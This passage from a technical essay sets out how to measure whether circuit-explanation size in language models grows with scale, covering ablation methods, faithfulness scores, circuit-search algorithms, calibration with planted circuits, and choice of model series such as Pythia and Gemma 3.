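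For a ladder experiment on one behaviour, resampling is better because it leaves out most of this general machinery. The replacement prompts need to be the same for every model, because different kinds of prompt may require circuits of different sizes. Prompts that swap the two names make the ablated parts push towards the wrong answer, while prompts with three unrelated names make them push towards neither answer.

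The search and the test should also use the same ablation. Makou and colleagues found their copying circuits with resampling ablation, under which average accuracy ranged from 42% to 96% across the five models. With mean ablation, the same circuits' accuracy was only 14–68%, and with zero ablation it fell to near chance for those from the larger models. Zero ablation is not always the harsher test, however. Drori found much smaller circuits with it than with mean ablation, probably because the pruning could exploit it. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), which studies how models adapt to languages with little training data, found that faithfulness was more variable under zero ablation. Some sets of attention heads preserved most of a model's accuracy on their own, yet removing them did much less damage than removing the circuit, probably because other heads could do the same work or because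 zeroing the other heads had removed interference.

It would also help to ablate random subsets of the parts outside the circuit, as the comment on Drori's post proposed. The experimenter should look at the worst few subsets as well as the average, because leaving half of the other parts in place often helps the circuit.

An adversary that picks the most damaging subset of the outside parts gives a much stricter test, as Bushnaq and colleagues' larger circuit for "her" showed. But the adversary has more parts to choose from in a larger model, so the test may get harder with scale and raise b. For a ladder, it is safer to test random subsets that always contain the same fraction of the outside parts.

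### Averages and single prompts

A circuit can match the model on average while failing on many individual prompts. Miller and colleagues measured the share of the logit difference that the IOI circuit recovered on each prompt. This share varied by up to 50 percentage points across the middle half of the prompts, and on a few prompts it was tens of thousands of percent.

Extreme percentages appear when the full model's score, which is the denominator, is close to zero. Suppose the model scores 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit scores 3.2 and 0.5. Dividing the average circuit score by the average model score gives 90%. Calculating the percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives 290%, because the second prompt's percentage is 500%.

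Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, propose a score that can't run away like this. Written in terms of the usual faithfulness F, it is

D = 1 − min(|1 − F|, 1)

D is always between 0 and 1, and it counts overshooting as an error. A circuit with F = 1.2 gets D = 0.8, the same as one with F = 0.8. When scores are averaged over prompts, overshooting on one prompt can therefore no longer make up for falling short on another.

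D is still unreliable when its denominator is small. In one of Wu and Barez's examples, a multiple-choice exam question, the model scores −0.04 on the normal prompt and −0.16 on the corrupted one, and the circuit scores 0.10. F is about 2.2 and D is 0, although the circuit's score differs from the model's by only 0.14. An experimenter should therefore set a minimum gap between the normal and corrupted scores in advance, and use only the prompts that meet it in every model.

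Requiring success on the worst prompt would be too unstable, because the worst of 1,000 prompts is usually worse than the worst of 100. A low percentile, such as the score that 90% of prompts exceed, doesn't have this problem. Breaking the results down by type of prompt is also useful. Miller and colleagues got consistently higher faithfulness for one order of the names than for the other, and Makou and colleagues cite work by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) in which the IOI circuit failed systematically on certain harmless inputs.

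### Sufficiency and necessity

Faithfulness measures whether a circuit is sufficient. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* also measures what it calls completeness, by ablating the circuit and keeping everything else. If the circuit contains everything that matters, the rest of the model should do no better than a fully ablated model. A perfect circuit therefore has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness score of 0.

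Completeness and sufficiency can give different exponents if larger models have more backup heads, because a complete circuit has to include the backups and a sufficient one does not. Explanation size as defined here depends only on sufficiency, so the size of a complete circuit should be reported separately.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) turned criteria like these into statistical tests and applied them to six published circuits. Makou and colleagues cite it as part of the evidence that many published circuits fail strict tests of both sufficiency and necessity.

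Passing a necessity test shows little without a baseline. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani compared the damage from removing a task's circuit with the damage from removing a random set of parts of the same number and kind, and with the damage from removing other tasks' circuits. Across five models and six tasks, circuits made of whole heads and MLP blocks were usually more important than the random sets but hardly specific to their tasks. With EAP-IG, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific.

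A large part of a head-level circuit may therefore be components that the model needs for almost any task. If the number of these components grows with scale, the circuit for every task will seem to grow. Removing another task's circuit in each model would show how serious the problem is.

### Testing only the selected edges

Makou and colleagues compared edge-level evaluation, which keeps only a circuit's selected edges, with source-level evaluation, which keeps every edge that leaves a selected node and makes the circuit look more accurate. They tested both on the core of edges that appeared in all their copying circuits for a given model. Accuracy was 12–62% with edge-level evaluation and 51–99% with source-level evaluation. The gap grew from 22 percentage points in Pythia-70m to 85 in Pythia-1.4b. This core is deliberately incomplete, so the gap would probably be smaller for a whole circuit.

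The increase with model size is a particular problem for a scaling experiment. A node in the first layer of Pythia-70m has 46 outgoing edges, and one in Pythia-1.4b has 392. Selecting one edge from such a node would also include up to 45 unselected edges in the small model and 391 in the large one. The larger model would therefore reach the target with fewer selected edges, and the estimate of b would be too low.

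### Causal scrubbing

An ordinary circuit test checks which parts of a network matter, but not whether the researcher is right about what they do. Redwood Research's 2022 method, *Causal Scrubbing*, tests both. If the researcher is right about what information each part passes on, certain activations can be swapped for others without changing the model's behaviour. The researcher makes those swaps at random and checks whether the behaviour stays the same.

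For IOI, the claim might be that the S-inhibition heads pass on only whether the repeated name came first or second. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the repeated name is John, which came first. The researcher can replace the heads' output on this prompt with their output on any other prompt that repeats the first name, such as "When Tom and Anna went to the park, Tom threw a ball to". If the heads also pass on the name "John", the replacement removes that information and the model may do worse. For parts that are irrelevant under the claim, the researcher can use activations from any prompt in the dataset.

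In its full form, the method treats every path through the network separately. Miller and colleagues note that this is often impractical because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. With heads and MLP blocks as nodes, Pythia-70m has a million paths from input to output, and Pythia-410m has about 10³⁰.

The test may also be too strict, which might explain why Gao and colleagues had such trouble satisfying it. In ordinary resampling, all the replacement activations come from the same corrupted prompt, so they are consistent with each other. Causal scrubbing can take them from many different prompts, which puts the model in a state that no real text would produce. Some of the damage may come from that state rather than from a gap in the explanation. A larger model has more irrelevant parts to scramble, so the damage could increase with scale even if the mechanism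 stayed the same. The circuit might then have to include most of the graph to meet the target, in which case its size would grow with the graph.

In Drori's experiments, however, circuits that worked differently from the full model passed a more lenient test. A reasonable compromise is to determine circuit size with ordinary resampling, then use causal scrubbing to check the interpretation of the finished circuit, at least in the smallest and largest models.

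### A standard to write down in advance

An experimenter could adopt the following standard before measuring any circuit. The numbers are starting points that a pilot study might change.

1. The metric is the logit difference between the right and wrong answers, on the same 1,000 prompts for every model, with each type of prompt equally common. Prompts with too small a gap between normal and corrupted scores in any model are left out.
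2. Both the search and the test use resampling ablation with the same corrupted prompts, at every token position. Only the selected edges carry normal information.
3. Faithfulness is the average of D over the prompts. The size at a given target is the smallest one from which the score stays at or above that target as more edges are added.
4. The main result is the size at 90%, with sizes at 70%, 80%, 85% and 95% beside it and a separate exponent for each. If a model reaches a target only with nearly its whole graph, the result is "no circuit found" and not a size.
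5. A second set of sizes uses an absolute target, equal to 80% of the weakest model's score.
6. For each circuit at the 90% target, the report gives F, the KL divergence, the task loss and the value of D that 90% of prompts exceed. It also gives the average and the worst tenth of results when random halves of the outside parts are ablated.
7. The necessity test compares removing the circuit with removing a random set of the same size and kind, and with removing another task's circuit.
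8. Every model also goes through the same search on a nonsense task.

The nonsense task needs a rule that the models had no reason to learn, such as choosing whichever of two names comes first in the alphabet. The full model scores about zero on this task, so the target can't be a percentage of its score. The search should instead aim for the logit difference that the real circuit reached at its 90% target. If the search finds no circuit that reaches it, the standard is strict enough to rule out at least this kind of accidental success. If it finds one, the real circuit should be much smaller, say less than half the size, in every model on the ladder. If it isn't, the experimenter should tighten the standard for all the models and measure them again before fitting an exponent.

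## Keeping the search method from driving the result

After fixing the unit and the faithfulness target, an experimenter still has to find the smallest circuit that meets the target. If a search returns a faithful circuit of 1,000 edges, a circuit of 300 edges might also meet the target. Every measured size is therefore an upper bound on explanation size. The overshoot is the measured size divided by the smallest possible size, and nobody knows it for an ordinary language model.

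A constant overshoot would raise a without changing the exponent b, but an overshoot that varies with model size would distort b. Suppose the smallest circuit has 500 edges in every model, so the true b is 0, and overshoot doubles with each tenfold increase in parameters.

| Parameters | Smallest circuit | Overshoot | Size found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 500 | 2 | 1,000 |
| 1 billion | 500 | 4 | 2,000 |
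| 10 billion | 500 | 8 | 4,000 |

The experimenter would calculate b = log 2 / log 10 = 0.30 and report that explanations grow with scale, even though only the search got worse. In general, if overshoot grows as N^c, the measured exponent is the true b plus c.

A larger model gives a search more edges to choose from, so c could be positive. But c can also be negative, for example if researchers tune the search more for their largest model, or compare old results on small models with results from a better method on large ones.

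### Three ways to search a graph

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, the method behind Makou and colleagues' copying circuits. ACDC starts with the whole graph, works backwards from the output and tests the edges into each node one at a time. If ablating an edge raises the KL divergence by less than the threshold, ACDC removes the edge permanently. Otherwise it restores the edge. Each test is run with all the earlier removals still in place.

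The order in which ACDC tests edges can change how many it keeps, even in a graph of three edges. Suppose edge C is enough for a task on its own, and edges A and B are enough together. If ACDC tests C first, it removes C, because A and B are still enough, but then it can remove neither of them and ends with two edges. If it tests A first, it removes A and then B, and ends with one. Conmy and colleagues found a case in their own experiments where the order mattered, and they say the method is not robust.

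ACDC runs the model at least once per edge, so the compute it requires grows with the number of edges times the compute per run. From Pythia-70m to Pythia-1.4b, the number of edges increases 61-fold and the number of parameters 20-fold, so the search takes about 1,200 times as much compute for the same number of prompts.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effects of all the edges at once. It runs the model on a normal and a corrupted prompt and records how much the signal on each edge differs between them. It then multiplies that difference by a gradient, the rate at which the model's score changes with the signal. This takes only two forward passes and one backward pass for all the edges, so compute grows roughly with the number of parameters alone. The experimenter ranks the edges by estimated effect and adds them from the top until the circuit reaches the target.

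The estimate assumes that the score changes linearly with the signal. It fails when the gradient is near zero at the normal prompt but replacing the whole signal would change the score a lot. EAP-IG reduces this error by averaging the gradient over several points between the normal and corrupted inputs. Neither version accounts for how edges work in combination.

Misranking a single edge can make a circuit much less faithful. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) found that the smallest EAP circuit for IOI containing at least 90% of the nodes in the manually found circuit had zero faithfulness. On subject-verb agreement, EAP probably did badly because it missed one crucial edge, from the input to the first MLP block. A crucial edge ranked too low may also explain why the parenthesis circuits in GPT-2 are so large.

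The third approach is to learn which edges to keep. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) train a mask for every edge, much as Gao and colleagues did for every node. An edge carries its normal signal when its mask is 1, the corrupted signal when its mask is 0, and a mixture of the two in between. Their method, Edge Pruning, adjusts all the masks together by gradient descent, then rounds each one to 0 or 1.

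Because the masks change together, Edge Pruning can account for interactions. It needs a lot of memory, since each node must be able to receive its own mixture of earlier outputs. It also has settings to tune, which Bhaskar and colleagues chose based on a few pilot runs.

They compared the methods on IOI in GPT-2 Small, with 200 prompts, one GPU and circuits of about 3.4% of the edges:

| Method | Time | KL divergence from the full model |
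|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 5.2 hours | 0.92 |
| EAP | 21 seconds | 3.47 |
| Edge Pruning | 46 minutes | 0.25 |

Each Edge Pruning run on CodeLlama-13B, whose graph has 3.9 million edges, took about 35 hours on 32 GPUs. That is about 1,120 GPU-hours, some 1,500 times as many as for GPT-2 Small. ACDC would need about 119 times as many tests as on GPT-2 Small, and each test would take around 100 times as much compute, for a total of roughly seven years on one GPU.

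### Searching among features

Feature dictionaries make the problem much bigger. If two layers have 12,288 features each, there are 151 million possible edges between them, more than the number of parameters in GPT-2 Small. A method that learns one mask per edge would have to train 151 million masks.

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduces CircuitLasso, a method that uses neither masks nor ablations. It records activations on many prompts, then predicts each component's activation as a weighted sum of the activations of earlier components. A penalty sets most of the weights to zero, and the remaining weights become the edges. The method needs one forward pass per prompt and no backward passes, but the regression still takes four times as much computation when the dictionaries double in size.

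On 17 small transformers with known circuits, CircuitLasso averaged 3.16 wrong edges, compared with 2.98 for EAP-IG, and took a third of the time. It ran on Gemma-2-9B in under two minutes, but only selected features in a single layer.

CircuitLasso finds predictive edges, but these may not be causal. In GPT-2 Small, it linked a feature for hunger and thirst to a later feature for words ending in "-self". Yin and colleagues call this a spurious correlation and attribute it to words that often occur in the same sentences. They also note that learned masks optimise faithfulness directly, while CircuitLasso doesn't. For measuring explanation size, CircuitLasso is best used to propose candidate edges, which an ablation-based search can then prune to the target.

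### How far the methods disagree

Makou and colleagues ran both ACDC and EAP-IG on their copying task. The last column of the table shows the size an EAP-IG circuit needed to reach just half of the full model's accuracy, as a multiple of the ACDC circuit's size.

| Model | Accuracy of ACDC circuit | Accuracy of EAP-IG circuit with as many edges | Multiple needed by EAP-IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 42% | 24% | 1.5 |
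| Pythia-160m | 92% | 15% | 2 |
| Pythia-410m | 96% | 9% | 3 |
| Pythia-1b | 93% | 6% | 3 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 88% | 2% | 5 |

At equal size, the EAP-IG circuits recovered only 2–15% of the full model's accuracy in the four models from 160 million parameters up, against 79–99% for ACDC. The gap also widens with scale. A line fitted to the multiples on logarithmic axes has a slope of about 0.35, so EAP-IG would have raised the scaling exponent from ACDC's 0.35 to about 0.7. That slope is slightly steeper than the doubling per tenfold increase in the invented example above. The multiples come from a coarse list of sizes, the largest of which was 5.

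This matters for Tigges and colleagues' result, because they used EAP-IG and found that circuits grow. Some of that growth could be overshoot. It is hard to say how much, because EAP-IG may be unusually bad at the copying task but a version of it had the best average performance on a benchmark that Makou and colleagues cite.

ACDC's threshold also affects circuit size. The factor of two to three that Makou and colleagues give for neighbouring thresholds covers the range from the setting below the chosen one to the setting above it. A single step changes circuit size by a factor of 1.4 to 1.8, which is still enough to change the scaling exponent. They filtered the candidate thresholds by accuracy, divergence and an expected size range for each model, and then a person picked one. This was reasonable for their purpose of comparing circuits within a model, but in a scaling experiment it lets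 an expectation about size influence the measured size.

The comparison can be redone at a common threshold of 0.00063 using the published counts. From the smallest model to the largest, the circuits have 590, 1,396, 2,073, 1,425 and 2,097 edges at that threshold. The exponent is 0.33, almost the same as before, but its 95% interval is narrower, running from −0.14 to 0.79 instead of −0.6 to 1.3. Without Pythia-70m, the exponent is 0.10.

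The biggest change is in the pair with identical graphs. With the thresholds that the reviewer picked, Pythia-1.4b's circuit was much smaller than Pythia-410m's, which gave b = −0.41. At the common threshold they have 2,097 and 2,073 edges, so the apparent decline disappears. (The circuits still differ in faithfulness, so none of these exponents is the right answer.)

Better methods can also produce false trends between studies. In 2024, Edge Pruning found an IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small with 1.2% of the edges (roughly 390) that was as faithful as ACDC's circuit with 3.2% (roughly 1,040). If someone had used ACDC on a small model and Edge Pruning on one ten times as large, this improvement alone would have given an exponent of −0.42. Edge Pruning's circuit for evaluating Boolean expressions in CodeLlama-13B has 1,041 edges, about as many as ACDC's IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small, a model a hundredth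 of the size. This similarity is not evidence about scaling, because both the method and the task are different.

### Many circuits for one job

Repeated searches rarely find the same circuit. Makou and colleagues ran ACDC three times per condition, using new prompts of the same kind each time. All three circuits shared 68–73% of their edges in Pythia-70m, but only 21–27% in Pythia-1.4b. The circuits were still interchangeable, in that each performed about as well on another run's prompts as on its own (a ratio of 0.99 to 1.02).

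The fall in overlap may exaggerate how much more redundant the larger models are. Because of memory limits, ACDC was run on 256 prompts in the two smallest models but only 64 in Pythia-1.4b, and its decisions are noisier with fewer prompts.

Bhaskar and colleagues saw something similar in GPT-2 Small when they ran Edge Pruning from 12 random starting points for each of three tasks. Any two circuits for the same task typically shared 50–70% of their combined edges, yet they were almost equally faithful. They were also almost equal in size, as expected, because every run aimed for the same size.

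Different circuits can explain the same behavior, which is less of a problem for measuring size than for interpreting a circuit. If ten different circuits of 400 edges all explain it, the explanation size is at most 400 whichever one the search finds. But a single run finds only one of many possible circuits, and it may miss a smaller one.

A search can also merge several mechanisms into one circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* tested this by mixing prompts from two unrelated tasks, addition and remembering which object is in which box. In Llama-3.1-8B, the mixed circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, at least as good as the circuits found for each task separately. But the addition circuit scored −0.17 on the boxes, so the two tasks don't share one mechanism. If larger models handle different wordings of a task in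 different ways, the circuit for the whole task could grow while the circuit for each wording stays the same size. Searching for a circuit on each wording separately would reveal this.

### Why no search can guarantee the smallest circuit

A graph has far too many subsets to check them all, and there is good reason to doubt that any cleverer method works in general. If a project needs 20 skills and each applicant has some of them, finding the smallest team that covers every skill is an example of a well-known hard problem called set cover. Nobody has a method that solves every case of set cover in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

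One can build a network in which each node stands for an applicant and the output is right only if the remaining nodes cover every skill. A method that always found the smallest faithful circuit would therefore solve set cover too. The standard shortcut for set cover, which repeatedly adds the applicant who fills the most gaps, can pick too many applicants by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of skills. Unless hard problems like set cover have fast exact solutions, no fast method can guarantee a much better result. In the worst case, then, theory predicts that the circuits found by fast methods will exceed the smallest one by a factor that grows with the size of the problem.

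Trained networks may be far from the worst case, and this argument gives no value for c. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* cites a paper on the subject, *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* by Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025).

### Running the search on a model ladder

The first precaution is to use the same search method and tuning rule for every model. Researchers should try the same list of settings on each model and take the smallest circuit that meets the target, without setting an expected size range or choosing by hand afterwards. They should judge the settings on prompts that the search didn't use. Bhaskar and colleagues separated their prompts this way because earlier researchers had tested circuits on the same examples they had used to find them.

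A number of training steps that is ample for a small model may be too few for a large one, so using identical settings for every model isn't enough. Bhaskar and colleagues gave Edge Pruning 3,000 training steps on GPT-2 Small and 6,000 on CodeLlama-13B, which has 119 times as many edges. No formula gives the right increase, so a practical rule is to keep doubling the number of steps on each model until a doubling shrinks the circuit by less than 5%, and to publish the circuit size at each step count. If the largest model's circuit is still shrinking when the money runs out, researchers should report its size with a warning or leave it out of the fit. The number of prompts should not fall as models grow, even if that means processing them in several batches.

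A final pass that tests removing each edge one at a time takes little compute and finds edges the circuit clearly doesn't need. For a circuit of 2,095 edges in Pythia-1.4b, this takes 2,095 tests, compared with 80,581 for the whole graph.

The experimenter should also run at least two methods that fail for different reasons. Edge Pruning and ACDC are a better pair than EAP and EAP-IG, which both use gradients to score edges separately, at least up to the size where ACDC becomes too slow. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest running a fast method such as EAP first to narrow the search for Edge Pruning, but Edge Pruning can't then recover an edge that the fast method wrongly discarded, so the second method should search the full graph. At each model size, the smallest faithful circuit found by any method gives the best upper bound on the minimum circuit size. The experimenter should also report the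 exponent from each method, since a large gap between them means that the choice of search method is affecting the result.

Each search needs repeating, say five times per rung, with different prompts and random starting points. Every model must get the same number of repeats, because the smallest of twenty results will usually be smaller than the smallest of five. Makou and colleagues tried keeping only the edges that appeared in most runs, which raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points. The combined circuit is therefore worth measuring as another candidate.

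Edge Pruning needs a separate run for each circuit size, so eight sizes with five repeats would take about 30 GPU-hours on GPT-2 Small and 45,000 on a 13-billion-parameter model.

### Measuring overshoot on known circuits

None of these precautions would reveal an overshoot that two methods share. For that, the experimenter needs models whose circuits are known in advance.

Models with known circuits exist, but they are small. Tracr compiles a program into the weights of a transformer, so the correct circuit follows from the program. Edge Pruning perfectly recovered the circuits of two Tracr models, one with two layers and the other with three. ACDC also recovered both circuits at any threshold when it used zero ablation. It did poorly on both when it used activations from corrupted prompts instead of zeros, so a calibration has to use the same ablation as the main experiment.

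Yin and colleagues compared search methods on 17 models from InterpBench, a set of 86 partly synthetic transformers with known circuits. Most of the methods' errors were missing edges: 72% for EAP, 75% for EAP-IG and 81% for CircuitLasso. The circuits they found were therefore mostly too small. This doesn't necessarily contradict the idea of an upper bound, because the comparison scored each circuit by its match with the known edges and didn't require it to reach a faithfulness target. A calibration should run the complete procedure, including the target, and then compare sizes.

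A scaling experiment needs the same known circuit planted in models of several sizes, with the same depths, widths and numbers of heads as the real models being studied. The rest of each planted model should perform ordinary text prediction, since a search could easily discard parts that do nothing. If the planted circuit has 200 edges and the search returns 300, 450 and 675 in models of 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion parameters, overshoot grows by half with each tenfold increase in size and c is 0.18. Subtracting c from a measured exponent of 0.30 on the real behaviour would then give 0.12, and the uncertainty in that result should reflect the uncertainty in both figures.

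The planted circuit might not be the smallest, because training could leave an unintended shortcut. If a search finds a faithful circuit with fewer than 200 edges, that circuit should replace the planted one as the reference.

Planted circuits are also tidier than natural ones, so they may understate how far the search overshoots on real behaviours. Planting two copies of the circuit, each sufficient alone, would make the test harder. The correct size is still that of one copy, so if the search returns pieces of both, the redundancy has caused an error. If this error is more common in the larger models, redundancy could also explain any growth in explanation size on the real ladder.

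## Choosing the models and the behaviours

A good search can still give a misleading exponent if the models differ in more than size, or if some of them can't do the task. Experimenters can use a public series of models or train their own, but most public series were built for other purposes.

### What to hold constant

Five things should stay the same from rung to rung:

- **Training data.** Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, trained eight sizes on the same text in the same order. They also trained a second copy of each model on a version of the text without near-duplicates. Makou and colleagues used the first copies because the second did worse on their copying task in early tests, so the data can affect competence even when the architecture is identical.
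- **Tokenizer.** If one model reads "Mary" as a single token and another reads it as two, the second model may need extra parts to handle the name. Venkatesh removed all names of more than one token from the IOI prompts.
- **Training recipe.** Some settings have to change with size. Pythia's peak learning rate, for example, falls from 0.001 for the smallest models to 0.00012 for the largest. The rule for choosing such settings should be the same for every model.
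- **Attention design.** Sharing keys and values between heads may concentrate circuits, as the comparison of Pythia with Qwen2.5 suggested. The number of heads that share them should be constant too, but it is 7 in Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-7B and 6 in Qwen2.5-1.5B.
- **Shape.** Depth, width and the number of heads should all grow by a fixed rule.

Shape matters even among models of the same size. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) includes models with 20 million parameters and four heads per layer, but different depths. Their validation loss falls from 1.29 with one layer to 1.06 with ten, then changes by less than 0.01 up to 48 layers. By Pythia's counting rules, the ten-layer model's graph would have 1,226 edges and the 48-layer model's would have 28,681. The deeper model could easily have a larger circuit, even though the two models have the same number of parameters and nearly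 the same loss.

### Pythia's irregular shape

Pythia meets the first four requirements well, but not the fifth. The last column of the table is the width divided by the number of heads.

| Model | Parameters without embeddings | Layers | Width | Heads per layer | Width of each head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 19 million | 6 | 512 | 8 | 64 |
| Pythia-160M | 85 million | 12 | 768 | 12 | 64 |
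| Pythia-410M | 302 million | 24 | 1,024 | 16 | 64 |
| Pythia-1B | 806 million | 16 | 2,048 | 8 | 256 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1,209 million | 24 | 2,048 | 16 | 128 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,518 million | 32 | 2,560 | 32 | 80 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6,444 million | 32 | 4,096 | 32 | 128 |
| Pythia-12B | 11,327 million | 36 | 5,120 | 40 | 128 |

Pythia-1B has fewer layers and heads than Pythia-410M, but each head is four times as wide. Ten heads therefore contain very different amounts of machinery in the two models.

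In *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics*, Wang, Tang and Qi (2026) studied how predictably a model's weights change during training. They left Pythia-1B out of every comparison across sizes for three reasons. One was its depth, and another was that it is the only model in the suite trained in the bfloat16 number format, which they considered reason enough by itself to exclude it. The third was that its checkpoint from step 116,000 seems to come from a different training run, though this doesn't matter for studies of only the final model.

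Pythia-1B's odd shape could still help show whether the number of specialised heads depends on the total number of heads or on the number of parameters. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* identified 27 specialised heads among the 144 in Pythia-160M and 65 among the 384 in Pythia-410M, or 17–19% in both. This constant share is partly a result of the method, which examined the top 30 heads in the first model and the top 80 in the second, or 21% of the total each time. Pythia-1B could provide a better test because it has 2.5 times as many parameters as Pythia-410M but only 128 heads. It should have 22–24 specialised heads if they are a fixed share of all heads, but more than 65 if their number grows with the number of parameters. An experimenter could therefore leave Pythia-1B out of the main fit and use it for this test.

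The measure of model size also affects the exponent. Embeddings, the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back, hold about 73% of Pythia-70M's parameters but only 15% of Pythia-1.4B's. Biderman and colleagues recommend leaving them out of the parameter count for most analyses. Doing so lowers the scaling exponent for Makou and colleagues' edge counts from 0.35 to 0.29, because the same circuits then span a 64-fold range of model sizes instead of a 20-fold one.

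Like Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-2.8B and Pythia-6.9B form a controlled comparison of width. *Mechanisms of Width Scaling in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) uses another set, Pythia-70M and two smaller models with 14 and 31 million parameters. All three have six layers and the same peak learning rate, and their widths are 128, 256 and 512, from smallest to largest. Ten separately trained runs are available for each. Their drawback is limited ability, since even the largest never learns IOI.

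### Equal tokens, equal loss or optimal compute

Even with the same data and recipe, one has to decide how long to train each model.

Every Pythia model was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which is about 4,300 tokens per parameter for Pythia-70M but 25 for Pythia-12B. According to Wang and colleagues, training loss was lowest around step 50,000 of 143,000 for Pythia-70M and around step 76,000 for Pythia-160M, and then rose, whereas Pythia-410M's loss was still falling near the end. Comparing the final models therefore means comparing small models that were getting worse with large ones that were still improving.

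Training every model on the same number of tokens does have an advantage for studying circuits, because each model then gets about the same amount of training after its circuit forms. Tigges and colleagues found that models of different sizes form the relevant attention heads after similar numbers of tokens, mostly between 2 and 10 billion.

**Equal loss.** An experimenter could instead compare checkpoints at which all the models predict text equally well. The larger models would then have seen far less text, which would distort the exponent if circuits change with further training. Intermediate checkpoints also come before the learning rate has finished its gradual fall. At Pythia-70M's lowest loss, the learning rate was still about three quarters of its peak.

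**Optimal compute.** To get the lowest loss for a given amount of computation, developers train larger models on more data. A common rule of thumb is about 20 tokens per parameter. Comparing models trained this way resembles real practice more closely, but it mixes the effects of parameters and data.

For a single behaviour, the best primary choice is to compare models trained on equal numbers of tokens, using the final models for the main measurement. Repeating the measurement at the point in training where the small models reach their lowest loss would show whether their later decline affects the result.

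### Separate terms for parameters and data

Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) shows how to separate the effects of parameters and data. The company trains models with a module that expresses their internal state partly in terms of 33,000 concepts that people have defined. It measured four properties: how accurately the module detects concepts, how well it separates labelled concepts from those the model discovers itself, how much of a prediction passes through the module, and how well the learned concepts match their labels. It then fitted each property m to

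m(P, D) = e ± (A/P^α + B/D^β)

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The constant e is the value that m approaches as both grow, A and B set the size of each effect, and α and β set how fast the effects fade.

When Guide Labs used only total compute, roughly 6 × P × D, the fits had R² values between 0.49 and 0.75 (R² is the share of the variation that a fit accounts for). With separate terms for parameters and data, the values rose to between 0.62 and 0.94. Some improvement is expected because the second formula has five adjustable constants and the first has three. But the second fits also showed that concept detection and separation depended mainly on parameters, while the match with human labels depended mainly on data.

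The useful part of the company's report is the design, which varies parameters and tokens separately. None of the four properties is explanation size, and the company is reporting on its own product. Its models are trained to be interpretable, so their exponents may not apply to ordinary models.

Explanation size may keep growing instead of approaching a limit, so a simpler formula suits it better:

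S = a·P^b·D^c

In Gao and colleagues' sparse models, widening a model made its circuits smaller and training it longer made them larger, which suggests that b and c can have opposite signs. The table shows the exponent an experimenter would get by fitting explanation size against parameters alone if b were −0.2 and c were 0.3.

| How tokens change with size | Exponent from parameters alone |
|---|---|
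| The same for every model | −0.20 |
| In proportion to parameters | +0.10 |
| Halved with each tenfold increase in parameters, to keep the loss equal | −0.29 |

The three experiments would show trends in different directions, although explanation size follows the same law in all of them. To estimate b and c separately, the experimenter needs models of the same size trained on different numbers of tokens, because no fit can separate b from c if tokens are always proportional to parameters. Researchers who extrapolate ordinary scaling laws face a similar problem, and the title of *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) suggests one solution.

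Parameter count can be divided further into width and depth. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) models a language model's loss with separate terms for width, depth and training tokens. The same approach would work for explanation size, provided that width and depth don't always grow together across the models tested.

### Public series of models

The table compares the main candidates among open models.

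| Series | Sizes | Training checkpoints | Runs per size | Main drawback for a ladder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 8, from 70M to 12B | 154 | 1 on each of two datasets | Irregular shape |
| PolyPythias | 5, from 14M to 410M | 154 per run | 10 | Smallest models fail many tasks |
| OLMo 2 | 4, from 1B to 32B | Many | 1 | Few sizes, and more tokens for larger models |
| Qwen3 (dense models) | 6, from 0.6B to 32B | Final models only | 1 | Training data not public |
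| Gemma 3 | 5, from 270M to 27B | Final models only | 1 | Different numbers of tokens at different sizes |

Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine new versions of each of five Pythia models for *PolyPythias*. An experimenter can use these to measure how much explanation size varies between models of the same size. The versions differ in both their initial weights and the composition of their training batches, so one can't tell which of the two caused a difference between them. Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters had sudden spikes in their loss and unusual accuracy. An experimenter should decide beforehand how to treat such runs, for example by reporting the results with and without them.

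OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, has public training data and intermediate checkpoints. Tigges and colleagues left it out in 2024 because some checkpoints were missing at the time. OLMo is a good second family for checking whether a Pythia result holds at larger sizes, but its four sizes are few for fitting a curve. Qwen3 has more sizes, so it is useful for the same purpose, but nobody outside the company that trained it can check how often a test sentence or fact appeared in its training data.

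The main reason to use Gemma 3 is that feature dictionaries already exist for it. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides SAEs and transcoders for every layer of all five model sizes. Few groups could do the same for another series, since the work involved storing about 110 petabytes of data, according to Google DeepMind (2025).

These dictionaries have the same numbers of features at every model size, usually about 16,000 or 256,000 per layer, so they are unlikely to be equally accurate for every model. At four layers of each model, chosen at roughly the same relative depths, McDougall and colleagues offer a wider choice of dictionary sizes, with up to about a million features for the residual stream. This helps researchers match the dictionaries by the loss they cause. Cross-layer transcoders, which are designed for tracing circuits through several layers, exist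 only for the 270M and 1B models.

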